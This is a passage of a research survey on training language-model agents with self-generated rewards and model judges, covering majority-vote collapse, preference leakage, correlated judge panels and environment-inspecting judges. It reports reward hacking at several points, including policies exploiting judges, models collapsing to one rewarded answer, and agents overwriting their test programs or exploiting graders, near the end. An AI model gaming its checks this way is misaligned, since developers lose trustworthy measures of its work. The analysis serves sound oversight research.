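Web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the improvement. The method with code checks also had both better tasks and better grading, so this comparison alone does not show how much each contributed. In a second experiment, the student instead imitated every attempt by the larger Llama 3.1 70B, successful or not, so grading played no part. The two sets of tasks then gave similar results, 32.2% and 30.1%. This suggests that grading explains much of the difference in self-improvement, although bad tasks may simply do more harm without a strong teacher.

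A manual review of 50 attempts found no false positives under the full filter. But those attempts came from the untrained model, so the review doesn't show whether a trained agent would find gaps in the programs. False negatives were common. For example, one request was to return "one of my latest orders", but the program accepted only one specific order.

Code also cannot correct a misreading of a word such as "buy" when the solution, program and failure cases all contain the same misreading. In the calculation environment, training on tasks that people had helped to design and inspect produced a better agent than training on the model's own tasks. The gains were also mostly specific to each environment, such as learning to ask a customer for an email address before looking up the account.

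### Self-reward on problems that are easy to check

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had a model grade its own answers to problems that are easy to check. One was Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 7 × 3 − 2 to make 19. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the game while a frozen copy of the same model graded its final answers.

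The wording of the judge's instructions determined whether training worked. With three of the four versions, the policy learned to exploit the judge, and its reward rose while its real performance suffered. The fourth version stated the rules most explicitly, and training with it worked about as well as training with an exact checker. The model made the individual judgments, but the researchers had refined its instructions to reduce false positives, and they used an exact checker to find out which version resisted exploitation. A developer without such a checker might have chosen one of the other three.

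In a second experiment, the same model wrote practice integration problems, solved them and graded the solutions. Its score on the qualifying exam for an integration contest at MIT rose to 43% and then levelled off. The team reports this as an 8% improvement, which is fewer than two problems on the 20-problem exam.

A judge of roughly equal ability did better. GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the exam, graded a model that scored 50%. That model rose to 67% and was still improving when the team stopped because of cost. Integration suits this arrangement because a judge can check an answer by differentiating it, which is much easier than integrating.

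Open-ended writing has no such check. In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B wrote four answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs. Each answer's reward was its share of wins, adjusted to stop longer answers from winning by length. The model also received a reward for comparisons that agreed with its overall ranking. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers graded by another language model, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

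The training used no outside signal, so the result is evidence that a model's own preferences can improve its writing, at least as another model judges it. But the reward for consistent comparisons cannot detect a mistake the model makes consistently. The run also lasted only a few dozen steps, and other self-generated rewards have seemed to work for hundreds of steps before failing.

### Training the judge without a teacher

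Another approach is to improve the judge first. Xu, Chen and colleagues built TIR-Judge, which can write and run Python code (*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In one example, a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words. A judge that only reads the poem puts it at 392 words, but running code to count the words gives 321.

The TIR-Judge-Zero version learns without examples from a stronger judge. The pipeline first trains the starting checkpoint with reinforcement learning. It then samples four judgments per prompt and keeps one that is correct and used the tool properly. Finally, it fine-tunes the starting checkpoint on the selected judgments and begins reinforcement learning again.

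Training raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy at picking the correct one of two answers from 60.4% to 76.3%. A version that first imitated Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.3%. Giving the untrained model a code tool raised its accuracy only to 60.8%, so the improvement came from learning to use the tool.

TIR-Judge-Zero was trained on about 26,000 examples with external labels, based on human preferences, known solutions and programs that test whether an answer follows instructions. It therefore shows that a model can learn to judge answers without a stronger model, provided that the labels are reliable. Xu and colleagues used the judge to select among finished answers and left using it to train a policy for future work.

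The methods differ in how much they leave to the model:

| Method | From the model | From outside |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, tool use | Tasks, checking programs, attempts | Running code, environment data, a sample task in the instructions |
| Simonds and colleagues, Countdown | Attempts and verdicts | An exact checker to compare judge instructions |
| Xu and colleagues, judging | Reasoning and code | Labels and running code |
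| Ou and colleagues, open-ended answers | Answers and comparisons | Prompts and rules about length and order |

### When agreement becomes the reward

A model can also grade itself by majority vote, without reading its answers. It attempts the same problem many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, with 32 attempts per problem.

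On two sets of maths problems, the model's best scores matched those from training with correct answers. On a third set, of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the level eventually reached by training with correct answers. Accuracy then fell sharply, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

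Accuracy rises early because the vote rewards exactly the correct attempts on problems where the right answer is already the most common. When a wrong answer is the most common, the vote trains the model toward it, but this lowers accuracy only slightly if right answers were already rare. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the model gets worse at some problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

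The proportion of correct rewards can also be misleading, because it counts wrong answers that correctly received no reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose that of 32 attempts, four share a wrong answer, two are right and the other 26 give different wrong answers. The vote rewards the four and correctly withholds the reward from the 26, so 81% of the rewards are correct even though every rewarded attempt is wrong.

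*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a majority vote drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. On a single problem, the model only becomes certain of an answer it already preferred. The collapse is more complete when the model finds one answer that earns the reward on every problem. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Both attempts earned the full reward because all the other attempts had also answered 0.

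A collapsed model has trouble recovering, because group comparison gives no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested a bonus for varied answers on a small model answering multiple-choice questions. In some settings, a bonus large enough to prevent collapse was too small to reverse it. Such a bonus also rewards variety whether or not the answers are right.

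Direct self-evaluation can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a model's answers to questions about its own solutions as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would rate highly.

Gupta and Joshi report that in one large comparison, every reward based only on the model's own outputs led to collapse, within about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Training on small problem sets is safer and has produced large gains, but some of those gains may have little to do with the reward. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Shafayat and colleagues used the same model, so their early improvement may partly reflect abilities that almost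 any training would have brought out.

### Why a few outside checks help so much

In the self-evaluation experiment, showing the evaluator the true answers to 10% of the problems prevented the collapse, and 1% was also enough.

This is surprising if one only adds up the rewards. Suppose a universal wrong answer always earns a reward on unlabelled problems and never on labelled ones, while honest work earns a reward 80% of the time on unlabelled problems and 60% on labelled ones. The universal answer would earn more reward on average as long as fewer than a quarter of the problems had labels.

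A likely explanation is that each attempt is rewarded relative to other attempts at the same problem. As the attempts at an unlabelled problem come to agree, their rewards become equal and stop affecting the model. On a labelled problem, right answers still get higher rewards than wrong ones, so even a few labels can supply most of the remaining training signal. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

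Labels help most where the model is confidently wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, labeling 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. If the majority answer is wrong on 26% of problems, random labels correct about a fifth of those errors and leave 21% of problems with a wrong target, while perfectly chosen labels would leave 6%.

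Software can also provide the outside check. Another system accepts a majority answer only if Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, confirms a proof of it. Training this way scored 35.4% across nine benchmarks, about the same as the 35.6% from training with correct answers. Lean does not check whether a model translated the question into formal language correctly, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right. The check still helped because the policy could not pass it through agreement alone.

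Even a poor checker can help if its approval alone does not decide the answer. In a third study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based checker approved were correct. Giving the approved answers extra weight in the vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the unapproved answers made the results worse.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that predicts what an agent would see after each action. The model could raise its judge's scores by adding praise for its own predictions. The developers therefore based part of the reward on fixed rules, which give no credit for praise when the correct output is known. For agents that act in real software, querying the order database could serve the same purpose.

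The timing of outside checks is less settled. Sun and colleagues find that a limited amount of outside data helps about equally at any stage, but their equations describe a model whose performance levels off rather than collapses. Once a policy answers 0 to everything, it no longer produces right answers for labels to reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled problems to decide when to stop training, which preserves the best version of the model but does not enable further improvement.

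## One model in several roles, and panels that share its errors

Outside checks help a self-grading model because they supply information it lacks. When one model writes the tasks, sets the criteria, filters the data and scores the result, the pipeline has no such information, however many checks it runs. The model is then a single point of failure, because one mistaken belief can pass through every stage without causing a noticeable disagreement.

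### One blind spot from the task to the test score

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* describes a phone task that shows how such a belief could spread. The agent had to create a note with a given name and text in Markor, an Android text editor. It typed both but never saved the note, so the file did not exist. The judges saw the right name and text on the screen and passed the attempt.

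People wrote that task, but suppose a model with the same blind spot runs a whole pipeline. It writes the request and sets the criterion that the note must appear with the right name and text. It then attempts the task and stops at the unsaved draft, as if the note now existed. When it filters the data, it judges that the draft meets the criterion and keeps the attempt. A student model trained on this example learns to stop at the draft. The first model then scores the student on new tasks of the same kind and passes its unsaved drafts too.

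If the student used to save its notes half the time, it may now never save them, while its measured score stays the same or rises. The developer is only comparing the model's outputs with each other, so the tasks look solvable, the attempts seem to meet their criteria and the student seems to perform as well as its teacher. The developer would discover that the notes are missing only by checking the phone's files.

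Suppose any given model has a 10% chance of having this blind spot. If one model fills all four roles, there is a 10% chance that the blind spot is present in every role, compared with 0.01% if four models with independent errors fill them.

Giving one model different instructions for each role does not make its errors independent. The phone study ran five older judging methods, with different prompts and different views of the attempt, on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. At least four of the five methods passed the agent in 27 cases where it had completed only part of the task. With GPT-5-mini there were only 5 such cases, so a second model would probably have caught most of Qwen's mistakes.

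Agent-as-Annotators also used one model for all these roles in training. But people wrote the final test and code graded it, so this kind of blind spot could have shown up as a lower score.

### Writing the test and grading it

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models both write a translation test and grade the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations. The table shows each model's average rank, where 1 is best.

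| Model that wrote and graded the test | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Every model ranked itself first. To separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it, the team also had an unrelated automatic metric grade the translations. Under that metric, models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own tests than on other models' tests. When the model also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

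Part of the advantage came from the choice of texts. When a model had to write a reference translation with each text, it produced texts that it could translate better. A model that has to supply a working solution with each agent task may similarly avoid tasks it cannot do, and its results on the tasks it did write would not reveal the gap.

The study measures bias relative to the other two models' rankings, not human judgment. It also uses languages that the models know poorly, in which each model's writing is repetitive and distinctive. The size of the effect may differ for agent tasks.

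### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a student model that learned from the judge's own writing, or from a related model's. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The students started from base models without chat training, so they had not already learned another chat model's style. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two sets of open-ended questions.

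The leakage score compares the win rates given by two judges, each related to one of the two students. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other judge. The teacher's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students, so a score of 23.6% corresponds to win rates of about 62% and 38%.

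The table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini varied with the relation between the judge and the model that generated the training data. The students were versions of Mistral 7B.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The generator had learned from the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
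| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

A developer can therefore pass on a judge's preferences through an intermediate model with hardly any loss. This is hard to trace because companies rarely publish which models produced their training data.

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but all the large scores in their main experiment involve Gemini. Pairs with Gemini scored between 16.4% and 27.9%, while the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored −0.1% with one student and 1.7% with the other. The score also has no human reference, so it shows that two judges disagree in a self-serving direction but not which one is wrong.

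A smaller test did use human labels. GPT-4 compared answers from a student model trained on its outputs with answers from an unrelated model. When people had preferred the unrelated model's answer, GPT-4 chose the student's 17.8 points more often than it made the opposite mistake. Different instructions did not help, but adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

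The effect seems to come largely from style. Rewriting the answers to remove their characteristic style, while keeping their content, cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Leakage was weakest on mathematics.

The score also depends on the training method. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the large model's preferences between pairs of answers instead of imitating its text. By analogy, an agent that imitates a teacher's trajectories should pick up more of the teacher's style than one trained with the teacher's verdicts as its reward, but nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

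### Self-preference with fixed criteria and on phones

Self-preference, a model's tendency to grade its own work too favourably, persists even when criteria have a definite answer and so leave less room for style. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that code can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or a program passes a particular test. For each judge, they divided the false positive rate on its own answers by the rate on unrelated models' answers.

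On programming, this ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few errors were far more common on its own programs, giving it the highest ratio, about 20. A high ratio may come from repeated misreading rather than favouritism. A model that misreads a problem writes a program for the wrong problem, and it may misread it the same way when it judges. On simple writing instructions, only two judges had ratios clearly above 1.

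Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points on medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective. The reference was a majority vote of five models, so errors those models share would not count as errors.

The phone study offers some counter-evidence, because it found no general leniency towards a judge's own family. The one possible exception was GPT-5-mini with the simple baseline method, but it overestimated its own family's success rate by 4.6 points, within the range of 1.8 to 5.1 points for the other three agents.

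These findings are compatible. Li and colleagues' judges compared pieces of writing, so style could influence them directly. The baseline judge on phones saw screenshots and actions but not the agent's reasoning, so it saw little of the agent's style. Sharing a model family is also a weaker connection than having written the training data. But a judge without favouritism can still have blind spots. Qwen's judges passed unfinished work even though they graded their own family harshly.

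### Repeated votes from one model

The simplest panel runs one model several times on the same question and takes the majority verdict. This reduces errors that vary from run to run. If each run has an independent 20% chance of misjudging an attempt, the majority verdict of five runs is wrong 5.8% of the time.

On an attempt that falls into a blind spot, the judge may be wrong 80% of the time, and the same vote raises the error rate to 94.2%. Suppose one in ten attempts falls into the blind spot. A single verdict is then wrong 26% of the time overall, and a vote of five about 15% of the time. More votes bring the rate down towards 10% but never below it, because the majority ends up always wrong on attempts in the blind spot. The votes there also become nearly unanimous, so the developer loses the disagreement that might have prompted a closer look.

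### What nine judges are worth

Using different models is a more serious remedy. Its value depends on how often they make the same mistakes. The average of *k* independent errors with variance σ² has variance σ²/*k*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance is instead σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The panel is therefore worth as many independent votes as

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

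Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the most common answer among 100 people. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes.

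Five such judges are already worth 1.95 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also counted the items on which all nine judges were wrong, because the average correlation does not determine that number. There were 51. The judges' error rates averaged 32%, so if their errors had been independent and equally likely on every item, the expected number would have been about 0.04. On 29 of the 51 items, all nine gave the same wrong answer. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

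The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

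Some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On a test with fixed correct answers, in which judges choose the better of two chat responses, it was worth 1.99. None of these tasks involved agent trajectories, so the correlation between judges of agents could be higher or lower.

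### Different companies and different designs

Developers often choose a second model from another company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a check on synthetic office tasks. One model family had both written the tasks and judged their quality, with up to ten rounds of revision, so the developers added a filter from another family. The filter voted three times on five kinds of defect and kept only about 42% of the tasks that the first family had accepted.

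The second family gave different verdicts, but this does not mean that 58% of the tasks were faulty, because the filter used different questions and may have been too strict. The developers do not report human labels for the rejected tasks. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) describes another response to the same problem, a pipeline that ties the rubrics for slide-making tasks to source documents and checks each stage against others, so that no step is used to verify its own output.

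*CoEval* (2026) describes a panel that excludes every judge from the tested model's own vendor. This prevents a model from favouring its own family, but it does not make the remaining judges independent. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel made up of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine was worth.

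Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity can bring so little. If two judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, by replacing one judge with a more diverse partner, reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the new judge is slightly less accurate and accepts 24% of false claims, the share rises to 9.2%.

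Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in 15 open models by training simple classifiers to predict, from each model's internal activations, whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second judge's accuracy can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different company.

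Judges with different designs can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation, with 2026 language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges graded essays, dialogues and other texts against rubrics. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, against the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

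Part of this overlap may come from the human labels. People often apply conventions that a rubric does not state, and judges that read only the rubric will all miss them. The effect on a training pipeline is the same either way, because the judges agree on a standard that differs from the human one.

### Errors grow more alike as models improve

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more accurate models share more of their errors. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the paper introduces a measure that, like Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, here calculated from each model's accuracy. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

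They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among instruction-trained models. The models date from early 2025 or earlier. Rao and Callison-Burch's results show that errors still overlap heavily among 2026 models, but they don't show whether the overlap has kept growing.

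Judges also tend to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer, and found this pattern for all nine, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. These are correlations, so they do not prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

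Models also seem to learn less from a supervisor that is similar to them. The team trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger models gained 7.4 points on average and ended up more accurate than the weaker ones. They gained most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. If models keep growing more alike, panels will lose some of their value, and models will have less to learn from each other.

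### What a panel can guarantee under optimisation

Kohli's judges graded a fixed set of items. In training, the policy searches for whatever scores well, so the question is which errors it can still exploit when a panel sets the reward. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part *c* that all judges share and a part *u* that is private to that judge. For *k* judges,

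variance of the average error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*k*,

expected disagreement = [(*k* − 1)/*k*] Var(*u*).

Adding judges reduces the private part of the error but not the shared part. Disagreement between judges depends only on the private part, so it can't be used to estimate the shared error. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal the shared error. If all the judges score an answer two points too high, their scores are the same as if the answer really were two points better.

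A panel can still keep the policy from exploiting an error that only one judge makes. If one of three judges accepts a false report of a purchase and the other two reject it, a majority vote gives the policy no reward for it. If all three accept it, the policy earns the same reward as it would from any one of them alone.

For a search that generates *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab bound how far that score can exceed the answer's true quality. If *v* is the variance of the average error, the expected excess is at most

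√(2*v* ln *K*).

The bound assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The table applies the bound to judges whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, using Kohli's correlation as an example.

| Judges | Best of 16 answers | Best of 256 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.35 | 3.33 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.78 | 1.11 |

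The correlated panel lowers the bound by about a third, to 1.59, while independent judges would lower it by two thirds. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would only lower it to 1.47. Searching through 256 answers instead of 16 raises the correlated panel's bound almost to a single judge's bound for 16 answers.

Afrin and Shihab found that panels gave a modest benefit. They had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems and let panels drawn from five judges choose among them. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. It also overstated the quality of its choices by less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably chose better answers than the plain average. Only about 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the panel often had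 no correct answer to choose.

The guarantee does not extend to full reinforcement learning, where the policy changes in response to the scores. The policy can move towards answers on which the judges' errors are larger or more correlated than when the developer measured them. Afrin and Shihab describe earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which panels of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Differences that existed between the models before their final training helped more than differences introduced during it, and the policy could still exploit errors that all the models shared.

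### A judge that its provider can change

Many pipelines use a judge hosted by a company that can update or withdraw it. In their work on preference leakage, Li and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 as a judge in the main experiments, but it was no longer available when they tested the effect of removing style, so they used Gemini 2.0. A substitution like this makes it hard to compare results from before and after it.

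An update to a judge model may go unnoticed, unlike a withdrawal. Rao and Callison-Burch requested their language-model judges by names without a version date, which a provider can later assign to a newer model. They also left the amount of reasoning at each provider's default in their main runs. For DeepSeek, which they reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, that default was undocumented. Someone who sends the same requests later may therefore get verdicts from a different judge.

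In Rosset and colleagues' tests, the WebVoyager judge became much stricter when its underlying model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. For an agent that actually succeeds in 20% of its attempts, the switch would lower the measured success rate from 51% to 19% at the error rates they found. If the switch happened during reinforcement learning, the policy would suddenly stop earning rewards for some behaviour it had just learned. The new judge is better in this case, but an update could also introduce a loophole.

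A panel of hosted judges can keep running when one provider withdraws a model, but a change to any provider's model can change the reward. Developers can avoid both problems by keeping their own copy of an open-weight judge, although it may be less accurate than the best hosted models.

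## Checking the judge against evidence outside it

The judges that passed the unsaved note were all given the same screens but not the phone's files, which held the deciding evidence. Developers can give a judge access to such evidence. They can also have people label a sample of attempts and use those labels to correct the judge's statistics, or let the judge withhold a verdict when evidence is missing.

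### Judges that inspect the environment

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that starts work after the agent has stopped. The judge first explores the device to learn which apps are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised, and then writes a rubric. If the request is to save a note, the rubric requires a saved note with the right text. The judge uses the location of the app's notes folder to find the note, but does not make that location an extra condition for success.

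For each criterion, the judge then chooses a check, such as a screenshot, a file read or a database query. Its tools cannot change anything on the device. The judge treats a stored file or database entry as an observation, but treats the agent's statement that it has finished as a claim, which can suggest where to look but never satisfies a criterion. The judge can confirm a criterion from one observation of stored data, but needs two separate checks to reject it. Under fixed rules, the attempt passes if the evidence confirms every mandatory criterion and fails if it refutes any of them. Otherwise the judge abstains.

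The team compared VeriCUA with a judge that saw only the request and the last screenshot. They took the reference labels from the benchmarks' own checkers and counted an abstention as a fail.

| Environment | FPR, screenshot judge | FPR, VeriCUA | Attempts on which VeriCUA gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
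| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

On AndroidWorld, the screenshot judge passed six of about 40 failed attempts and VeriCUA passed three, a difference of three attempts. The other two results are firmer. On OSWorld, the screenshot judge passed 56 of 201 failed attempts and VeriCUA passed 28. The agents and both judges all ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so outside evidence reduced the errors without a second model.

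When the team restricted VeriCUA to what it could see on the screen, it still passed three failures on AndroidWorld, so reading files did not itself lower the false positive rate. But the restricted judge reached a verdict on only 45% of attempts. The strict rules about evidence probably kept false positives down, and access to stored data let the judge confirm more of the real successes.

Some of the remaining errors are in the reference labels. Sun and colleagues estimate that the official checker was wrong about 18 of the 28 OSWorld attempts that it failed and VeriCUA passed. In a separate audit of recorded attempts, a model from another family reviewed 81 cases where VeriCUA contradicted the official label, and agreed with VeriCUA in 51. That model may make the same mistakes as VeriCUA, so the audit is better for finding suspicious labels than for deciding whether they are wrong.

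The advantage shrinks when the judge has only a recording. On the human-labelled attempts in *OSReward*, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the same model judging in a single call. On the 284 hardest attempts, VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time and the same model in a single call 57.0%, but the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7% in a single call. VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per recording, whereas with a live phone it needed about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds.

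*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better a given model judges when it has access to the agent's environment. The benchmark contains 516 attempts at 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, or office programs. For all but the web tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could examine the final state. They scored judges by F1, which combines precision (the share of passed attempts that had succeeded) with recall (the share of successful attempts that the judge passed).

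Letting the judge inspect the environment raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gain depended heavily on the task. GPT-5-mini gained 31.2 points on presentations but only 1.8 on one type of database task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without access, more than GPT-5-mini scored with it, so a stronger model can still beat a weaker one that inspects the environment. Even a score of 77.3 leaves many errors, since a judge that passes everything scores 67 if half of all attempts succeed.

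More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. More rounds of interaction helped in the task types where the team varied them.

Neither system can correct a misreading of the request, because reliable evidence can show that a criterion was met even when the criterion is wrong. Many live services also keep their records private, so the judge has access only to the order details that the customer can see.

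### Training on attempts that a judge has tested

Better verdicts matter for training only if they lead to better agents. Hao, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *INTERLOCK* with synthetic office tasks, in which an agent works through a folder of records, rules and half-finished documents. Qwen3.6-27B attempted each of 3,278 tasks five times. Two judges, built on the same model and using the same rubrics, then selected attempts for training. One judge read a text version of the folder before and after the attempt, with a list of the changes. The other could open the same files and run scripts on them.

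The team fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on each selection, with the same training budget, and tested both copies on three outside benchmarks.

| Training data | AutomationBench | JobBench, main | JobBench, easy | Harvey LAB (legal work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 14.1 | 54.5 | 74.0 |
| Selected by the text-only judge | 13.2 | 15.1 | 56.5 | 75.3 |
| Selected by the judge that ran checks | 18.3 | 18.5 | 61.1 | 77.9 |

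On AutomationBench, the first copy solved 79 of 600 tasks after training, down from 86 before, and the second solved 110. The judge that ran checks wrote only 11% more text per attempt, but this excludes the tool output it had to read.

In one attempt at a task, a recovery plan allocated 970 units of a part when only 770 were available. Such a plan can read well, but a short script that adds up the allocations exposes the error.

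This is the closest thing to a controlled test of an inspecting judge in agent training, but it covers only one model and one round of fine-tuning. It measures the trained agents rather than the judges' verdicts, so it doesn't show how many failures each judge missed. GPT-5.5 also graded the JobBench and Harvey LAB results.

Both judges also relied on rubrics written by a model. To catch bad criteria, INTERLOCK has one reviewer check that the task and the rubric keep every original requirement. A second reviewer sees only the request, the folder and the rubric, and checks that the materials support each criterion. Both reviewers are models, so they may share the rubric author's misreadings and fail to catch them.

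A model judge can provide a better training reward than code that reads the software's state. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents on three groups of OSWorld tasks. The reward came either from the official code checkers or from a judge with 9 billion parameters that examined recorded screenshots one at a time. Across two agent models and the three groups, agents trained with the judge scored 3.3 points higher on new tasks (standard error 1.15), even though the official checkers graded the test. Agents trained with the checkers did better on the training tasks.

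In the phone study, by contrast, training with the code checker produced the best agent. SeekJudge returns a graded score that also reflects individual steps, so its advantage may come from a more detailed reward rather than more accurate verdicts. Each group contained only 12 to 24 training and test tasks.

### Evidence that the agent can alter

Files and databases are outside evidence only if the agent cannot tamper with them. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a policy could overwrite the program that tested it. In one experiment, hacking reached 80% to 90% of attempts. Agents that use tools also exploited script-based graders, in up to 22.3% of attempts across 13 leading models. Hardening the graders reduced the overall rate of exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' real success rate.

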